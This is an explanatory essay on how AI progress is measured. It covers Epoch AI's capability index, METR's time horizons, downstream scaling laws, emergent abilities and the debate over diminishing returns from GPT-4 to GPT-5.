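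Anthropic has an internal version of Epoch AI's calculation, the AECI, which appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Outsiders can rerun Epoch AI's calculation with its published code, but Anthropic's figures are much harder to check because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

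### How steady progress can look like a boom and a plateau

Suppose that five successive models improve by equal amounts, so that α(C − D) on some benchmark rises in steps of 2. The formula gives these scores:

| α(C − D) | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −1 | 27% | 22 |
| 1 | 73% | 46 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 |
| 5 | 99% | 4 |

Under the formula's assumptions, nothing unusual happened with the third model or the fifth, though someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough with the third and a stall with the fifth.

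Something similar happened on two real mathematics tests. Epoch AI publishes scores for both the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME, and the first three tiers of FrontierMath:

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini, high effort | 136.8 | 47% | 1% |
| o3, high effort | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
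| GPT-5, high effort | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

From o3 to GPT-5, the mock AIME score rose by only 7 points after two gains of about 40. On FrontierMath, the same step brought the largest gain of the three. Someone who followed only the mock AIME would have concluded that progress was ending, while someone who followed only FrontierMath would have concluded that it was accelerating. The ECI rose by 5 to 8 points at each step. Both tests help determine the ECI, so the table illustrates the formula but doesn't prove it.

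A single number also doesn't show which kinds of task a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. A developer that shifts its effort from images to code can therefore gain or lose on the index depending on which tests it includes.

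The ECI also depends on how long a model reasons, which makes it harder to use for studying the return to training compute. Epoch AI scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a large reasoning budget. That difference is more than a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it required no additional training.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon uses almost the same curve as the ECI, but it replaces a test's estimated difficulty with a more tangible measure, the time people need to do a task. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each.

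METR first pays skilled professionals to do a task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that successes in 1 hour and 4 hours make a 2-hour task. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert. It then has a model attempt every task several times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally it fits a curve to the results:

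p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

The probability that the model succeeds at a task is p, and t is the time a human takes to complete it. The values of h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

With a slope of 1, the odds of success are the model's horizon h divided by the task length t. A model with a horizon of 4 hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a 1-hour task, which is an 80% chance of success, so its 80% time horizon is 1 hour. On a 16-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

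A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 4 hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model has an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also varies greatly by type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

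### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that are shorter and many that are longer. In January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 take people 8 hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

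METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Comparisons between models that attempted the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but a difference of 10% or 20% between two horizons is still very weak evidence that the models differ in ability.

A March 2026 analysis by METR shows how much estimated horizons depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. When METR replaced all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, and removing them lets the curve fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to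 35%.

Individual tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of that change came from a few machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so the small number of tasks probably caused the drop more than contamination did.

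The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the times by the same amount leaves the trend unchanged. The trend could change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but the published data are not sufficient to test this.

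*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make room to measure further gains, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, so the measurements will probably rely more on estimated human times.

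### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the ECI is an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. Differences between scores can then be compared, so one can say that one generation gained twice as much as another.

The main objection to both the ECI and the time horizon is that test results may establish only the order of models, while the size of the gaps comes from the formula. If three yearly models have capabilities of 0, 1 and 3, progress was twice as fast in the second year as in the first. Replacing each capability C with log₂(1 + C) gives 0, 1 and 2, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress steady. With each benchmark's curve redrawn to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same scores as the old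 one. Only the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and slope, rules out the new scale.

The evidence for the S-curve in particular is thin. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It accounted for 87% of the variation in scores, compared with 86% for the S-curve, and the two were about equally good at predicting scores held back from the fit. But on any single benchmark, they give different sizes for the same gain. Going from 27% to 73% takes as much added capability as going from 5% to 27% on the S-curve, but about twice as much on the straight line. Using many overlapping benchmarks should reduce this difference, since the middle of one test's curve often covers the flat part of another's, but it can't remove the difference where few tests overlap.

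Hours of human work need not be proportional to a model's ability, so this objection may also apply to the time horizon, even though hours are real units with a real zero. If seven tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes, and each new model solves the next-longest task, then steady growth in the number of tasks solved becomes exponential growth in time. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* recovered the exponential trend in METR's data using only each model's overall accuracy and the spread of task lengths, without information about which tasks the model had solved.

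Taking hours literally as a measure of ability also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer program to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3. If GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of two seconds, the advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was about 13 doublings, ten times the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

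Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast progress through the easier range would have looked like a sudden acceleration.

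The ECI and the time horizon agree well with each other, but neither can establish whether progress is "really" linear or exponential. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If a model family gained 10 points a year, the same progress would therefore look steady on the ECI chart and appear as a yearly quadrupling on the time horizon chart.

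### Tests that follow the models

People also choose benchmarks with current models in mind. METR acknowledges in its list of limits that, like most designers, it mainly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, new tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning became more useful for telling models apart, and developers were training those same skills. An index that adds such tests gradually becomes an index of those skills. Its scores can then rise faster because its contents have changed, even if progress across a fixed range of abilities has not sped up.

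The slope α is meant to correct for tests that separate models more sharply than earlier ones did. This works only if the curves have the assumed shape and enough models have scores on both the old and the new tests. METR's time horizon also joins separate sets of tasks, one of very short software tasks and one of longer ones. If the ECI and the time horizon both accelerate as models reach the newer, harder material, the two accelerations are not fully independent evidence.

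Ho and colleagues have some evidence that their scale doesn't depend much on which benchmarks they chose. When they repeatedly left out random groups of benchmarks, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to their main figure of 0.55. They also found that models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on other benchmarks, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither check would reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as the emphasis on mathematics and reasoning that Ho and colleagues think is likely.

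The scale also predicts METR's time horizons, which were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, and kept the rest for checking. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% when they used GPQA Diamond alone. If the scale merely reflected its own formula, it would not be expected to do better than a good single test, although the logistic curve used to calculate time horizons may account for some of the agreement.

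The support for the ECI scale most relevant to returns to scaling comes from training compute. The ECI is calculated without any information about compute, yet within families of Llama models that Meta trained with the same recipe, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor added about the same number of units each time. This is a reason to prefer the scale to one on which the relationship is less simple, much as physicists prefer a temperature scale that makes their laws simple. But the evidence comes from only three families of four models each, all far behind the current frontier. And anyone who adopts the scale because it makes the return to compute constant cannot then cite that constant return as a discovery.

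## Do benchmark scores rise predictably with training compute?

With a fixed training recipe, average scores on many benchmarks rise predictably with compute over the range researchers have tested. The evidence comes from ladders, which are sets of models trained the same way with increasing compute. Researchers fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and check whether it predicts the scores of larger ones they held back. This curve is called a downstream scaling law because it describes performance on tasks that come after pretraining. Predictions get much worse when the small models score near zero or the training data change.

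### From compute to accuracy

The older approach has two stages, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out in their usual form. The first stage fits a curve from compute to loss, often the loss on the benchmark's own questions instead of on general text. The second fits a curve from loss to accuracy, commonly a logistic one:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets the curve's steepness. Loss is a convenient intermediate variable because it usually improves smoothly even while accuracy is still at chance.

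The drawback is that errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Suppose a four-option test has b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1 and k = 10. A model with a loss of 1.00 should score 62.5%. If the first stage predicts a loss of 0.95 instead, the forecast becomes 71.7%, so a 5% error in the loss becomes a 9-point error in the score.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

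−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a four-option test, a score of 70% becomes 0.6.

The formula resembles the power law for loss, but it produces an S-shaped curve. The table shows a hypothetical benchmark with α = 0.2 on which a model scores 50%.

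| Relative compute | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.5% | |
| 0.1 | 33.3% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 64.6% | 14.6 |
| 100 | 75.9% | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 8.1 |

On a benchmark that follows this law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts −log Q by 37%, but the gain in points is largest around a score of 37% and shrinks above it. Shrinking gains above that score are therefore consistent with the law.

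Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter and fitted their scaling law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those results were too noisy. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

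In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fit the smaller models closely but were inaccurate for the larger ones. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors.

They also repeated the experiment with C4, a collection of ordinary web text, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics. The same formula fit scores on eight general benchmarks well, but scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance. The constants A and α therefore describe how scores rise with compute for a particular set of training data, and they can't simply be carried over to the next model generation if the developer has changed the data.

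In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a law that predicts task scores from compute and prompt length to versions of two Llama 2 models. For Llama 2 70B, which used about five times more compute than the larger of the two, the predictions were off by 0.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points on three kinds of task. Most errors were somewhat larger for models from other families, and Gemma 2 2B scored 26 points higher on common-sense reasoning than the law predicted.

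### Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than loss

On many multiple-choice tests for pretrained models, the model doesn't write an answer. The tester works out how probable the model finds the text of each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step for five model families and 12 benchmarks:

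1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it out of everything it could write next.
2. Convert the logarithm into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question as right if that share is larger than any other option's.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result of each step. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step, converting to probabilities, did not change the ranking of models. After the third step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced that share further.

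The damage occurs when the wrong options enter the calculation. Larger models tend to give more probability to the correct answer, but they often give more to plausible wrong answers as well. A hypothetical question shows what can happen:

| | Correct answer | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Correct answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Right |
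| Larger model | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 37.5% | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the correct answer three times the probability that the smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong. Predicting whether a model will answer correctly would also require forecasting the probability of each wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that such forecasts might be possible, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

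Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because a shift between two weak options changes nothing, while a small shift towards a strong one can flip the result. But Krajewski and colleagues predicted total accuracy to within 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 3 points on HellaSwag, another of the same tests. The two findings are compatible because Schaeffer and colleagues measured how individual questions respond to compute, and an average can be fairly regular even when most of its parts are not. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI had seen the same pattern with GPT-4, when performance on some individual programming problems got worse with scale although the overall trend was smooth.

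### Sudden jumps

An older dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better than chance beyond it. If such jumps are common, the gain from one generation is weak evidence of how much the next will gain.

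Schaeffer replied in a 2023 paper that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of metric. As Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the argument, accuracy and exact match can jump while the probability of each token improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 2.8% of the time. That figure rises to 10.7% at 80% per token, 34.9% at 90% and 59.9% at 95%, so an ability would seem to appear from almost nothing to someone who looked only at whole answers.

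Later work found that the choice of metric explains some jumps in benchmark scores but not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who found that performance on certain tasks began to rise only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that some discontinuities persist under continuous metrics.

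Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly agrees with both camps. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could easily see a jump because the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

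The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, when they reset part of its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With the 1.5B version, every run scored around chance or above.

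These experiments used toy models and partly rebuilt ones because fully training a large model many times would be too expensive. Nobody knows how much this kind of luck affects frontier models. If it does, an unusually large or small gain on one task could partly come from luck in that training run.

### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Whatever causes the jumps, they create a practical problem. If every small model scores near zero on a hard test, there is no trend to extrapolate. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this by making the test easier in small steps. They gave models part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. They then fitted a single S-shaped curve to model scale and the amount of help:

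accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic function. F is a floor for models that can't yet do the task, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. A weak model with a lot of help behaves somewhat like a stronger model with less, so scores with help show the curve's shape. Setting H to 0 then gives a forecast for the original test.

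Researchers tested a hint-based prediction method on Delphi, a series of models pretrained with increasing compute. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main study, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted that Qwen2.5 32B would score close to 100% on the AIME, but it scored 12%.

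A thousandfold extrapolation is much longer than the one Krajewski and colleagues attempted, and it weakens claims that hard benchmarks are inherently unpredictable. But the forecast's accuracy depended on averaging several training runs at every scale except the largest. When Van Adrichem and colleagues used only one run per scale, the method's mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. They also had only one 10²³ FLOP model to predict, and Delphi was the only one of their five model families designed as a ladder with a single data recipe. The method also requires a correct worked solution to each problem, or a strong model that can supply equivalent help.

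### Tasks that plateau or get worse

Averages over benchmarks can hide tasks that scale badly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth and predictable way the usual formula assumes. Performance on the others was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or improved abruptly.

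The other 61% of tasks, counted as irregular, include some on which models improved abruptly and some that seem irregular only because the models compared were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but a clearer one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but scaled cleanly in another, which set up the test differently, for example in the number of answer options. A downstream law found with one test set-up may therefore not hold with another, even for a benchmark of the same name.

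Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that no simple formula can cover tasks whose scores rise, plateau and decline. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores for the rest of a training run from its scores in the first 20% and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss. The logistic curves had the advantage of using the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

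On some tasks the logistic curves were hardly useful. Their average error on MMLU was 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for predicting the average score in the data used to fit them. On model families outside that data, including one with a different architecture, their error was about four times as large as on new runs of models in the data.

This is good evidence against using one loss-to-accuracy curve for every model, but weaker evidence that scores are unpredictable within a fixed training recipe. Hu and colleagues fitted each logistic curve to models trained on 24 different datasets, and the relation between loss and ability depends on the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier findings that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even if they differ in size or architecture. Some of the logistic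 curve's error therefore probably reflects differences between the datasets.

Their own experiments suggest that scaling can also look irregular because researchers tune small models badly. They varied settings such as the learning rate for models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With four combinations of settings per model size, they found no scaling law. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning handicaps small models most and can make the return to scaling look larger than it is.

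Loss on general web text is an especially poor guide to benchmark scores when comparing models from different families. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by this loss and compared the ranking with their scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose to 0.81 when they instead used statistics on how well each model predicted expert solutions to the problems. The models differed in post-training as well as data, so a model with better reasoning skills might have no advantage at predicting ordinary web pages.

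### The best score at a given compute

Developers rarely release full ladders, but the public has access to thousands of finished models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used these models to ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the post-training methods of the time. They combined about 5,000 existing results with more than 2,000 new ones, mostly for openly available models.

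For each benchmark, the researchers estimated a boundary that 98% of models with similar pretraining compute should fall below. They used the 98th percentile rather than the maximum, which a single unusual model could distort. The boundary is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. They fitted it by penalising a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above it.

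Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the boundary changed over time. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next. The share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four benchmarks: GPQA, the reasoning tests BBH and MUSR, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The boundary moved up on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

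This check is less strict than it may sound, because an error of 2 percentage points can mean that 4% of newer models beat the boundary instead of 2%, and it doesn't measure by how much they beat it. The later periods were also only three months long, so a slow drift might go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence from models they evaluated themselves, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundary still lay above the best of these on most tasks, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

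At about 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, the best mathematics score seems to have risen substantially, while the best knowledge score has hardly changed. One analysis estimated the boundary at that level of compute as 54% on MATH Level 5 and 56% on MMLU-Pro. A separate analysis by model size, which included newer releases, estimated the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models in the latest period as 94% on MATH Level 5 and 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, but the comparison is rough because the two analyses used different data and formulas.

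Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. A new generation's gain in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the return to pretraining compute. A gain on a test of broad knowledge is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. The boundary describes the best models, not the effect of adding compute to a particular model.

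Ruan and colleagues introduced an earlier method, the observational scaling law, in 2024. It uses public models and requires no new training runs. They summarised each model's benchmark scores as a few underlying capabilities, then estimated how those capabilities grew with scale in each model family. Cai and colleagues object that the method needs a separate scaling coefficient for every combination of family and benchmark, which makes the results hard to interpret and the predictions weak.

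Their own latent-variable model, described earlier, shares information between families. With a single skill, it has the form

θ = a + βx

expected score = γ + (1 − γ)σ(λθ + b)

Here θ is the model's skill, a is its family's efficiency, and x is the model's size and training data. γ is the guessing score, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the skill, and b is how easy the benchmark is. The full version has several skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, and a benchmark can draw on more than one.

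The coefficient β is the same for every family, so the statistical model can estimate how much a family gains from scale even if only a few of its members have scores. It treats a new family's efficiency as a random draw, so forecasts for that family are uncertain until at least one of its members has some benchmark scores. The same applies to a new generation with a new recipe.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

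The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a thousand times the compute of the largest Delphi model and about 2,500 times that of the largest models Krajewski and colleagues used to test their law. Small disagreements between curves can become large when the curves are extrapolated that far. Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOP scores 5% on a hard benchmark, and the direct law holds with α equal to either 0.15 or 0.20.

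| Training compute | Score if α = 0.15 | Score if α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| 4 × 10²² FLOP | 11% | 13% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 50% | 65% |

At 4 × 10²² FLOP, the end of the range that Krajewski and colleagues tested, the two curves differ by about 2 points, no more than the law's average error. At 10²⁶ FLOP they differ by 15 points. The law might also stop holding between those two scales, and the 6.7-fold test could not have detected this.

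Developers can reduce how far they must extrapolate by training a series of smaller models with the recipe they intend to use, up to a size close to the final scale. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI did this for GPT-4, forecasting its performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. A final score well below such a forecast would be evidence that returns had fallen short of the trend, provided the smaller models were well tuned and the test was unchanged.

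Someone who sees only the scores of two released models has no such forecast to compare them with. The controlled studies make it reasonable to expect that more pretraining compute, with the same data and methods, would still raise average scores on tests that have room for improvement, but they don't show how large the gain should be at 10²⁶ FLOP. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to pretrained models and warn that later training can change the scores, so the law can't be used to estimate what reinforcement learning adds to a commercial model.

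## Did returns diminish between GPT-4 and GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was much better, but many people took its release as a sign that scaling had stopped working. The evidence for this is weak, mainly because OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. GPT-4.5 is a better test of scaling, and its results were mixed. The dispute continues, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI now describes scaling as hitting limits.

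### The case for falling returns

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models. *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* shows a huge jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and little change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version at the time. MMLU was nearly saturated, and Marcus conceded that a model at 85% cannot gain another 30 points, so he turned to Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which models were still far below bright humans. GPT-4 was well ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo there too, and two versions of GPT-4 Turbo were only modestly ahead of GPT-4.

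The puzzle deals with the ceiling, but both plots compare models without showing how much compute each used. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but the blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. If so, the flat end of the plot shows what happened while OpenAI was not scaling up. It also covers only 13 months, compared with 34 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Marcus had good evidence that OpenAI's models had improved slowly for a year, but not that extra compute had stopped helping. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in the month Marcus published the plot.

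The press reports of late 2024 were about an actual scale-up. The Information reported that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models was slowing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion, the next model, was better at language but not reliably better at programming. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, and employees of Google and Anthropic described similar disappointments. One cause was a shortage of good text that was new to the models. OpenAI had tried synthetic data, or text written by other models, but this made Orion too much like its predecessors.

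These reports support the claim that returns fell short of what developers expected, though they included no scores. The detail about the first quarter is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rest of the run multiplied the compute by four, and under Kaplan and colleagues' power law a fourfold increase lowers the loss by only about 7%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company saw no evidence of levelling off. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, thought the age of scaling had ended and an age of discovery had begun.

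In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, in a statement reproduced on LifeArchitect's page *GPT 5*. The model was poorly received. OpenAI's own launch video drew attention to how little it improved on GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that tmychow estimates cost about a fiftieth as much. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

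GPT-5 then seemed to confirm the pattern. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day article, said the industry had gone from giant leaps to incremental gains. The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. The computer scientist Cal Newport discussed these events in an article for The New Yorker and a blog post about it. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their leaps to larger models and more pretraining, that this approach yielded less after GPT-4, and that companies then turned to post-training, which improves particular skills. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He also quotes Marcus, who did not hear many companies say that 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's.

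Newport makes two claims. One is that extra pretraining compute added less ability than before, which GPT-4.5's scores can help to test. The other is that higher benchmark scores stopped bringing much practical value, which the scores themselves can't settle. Newport is right that progress moved to post-training, but the benchmark gains that followed were not small. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. The index includes many tests of mathematics and code, so this faster rise is still compatible with Newport's view that the gains were narrow.

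Other critics judged GPT-5 by its cost. In the comments on Yadav's *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, one reader argued that OpenAI had tried and failed to build something much bigger and better than GPT-4, so GPT-5 was a poor result for two years and untold billions of dollars. Another replied that the compute for a much bigger run wasn't available yet, and that OpenAI had better models it hadn't released. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues instead that reasoning training had become the cheaper way to improve a model, and that competition left OpenAI too little time to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI's choice shows that pretraining gave less improvement for the money than reasoning training did, but not that the returns to pretraining had fallen.

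### Comparing the two steps

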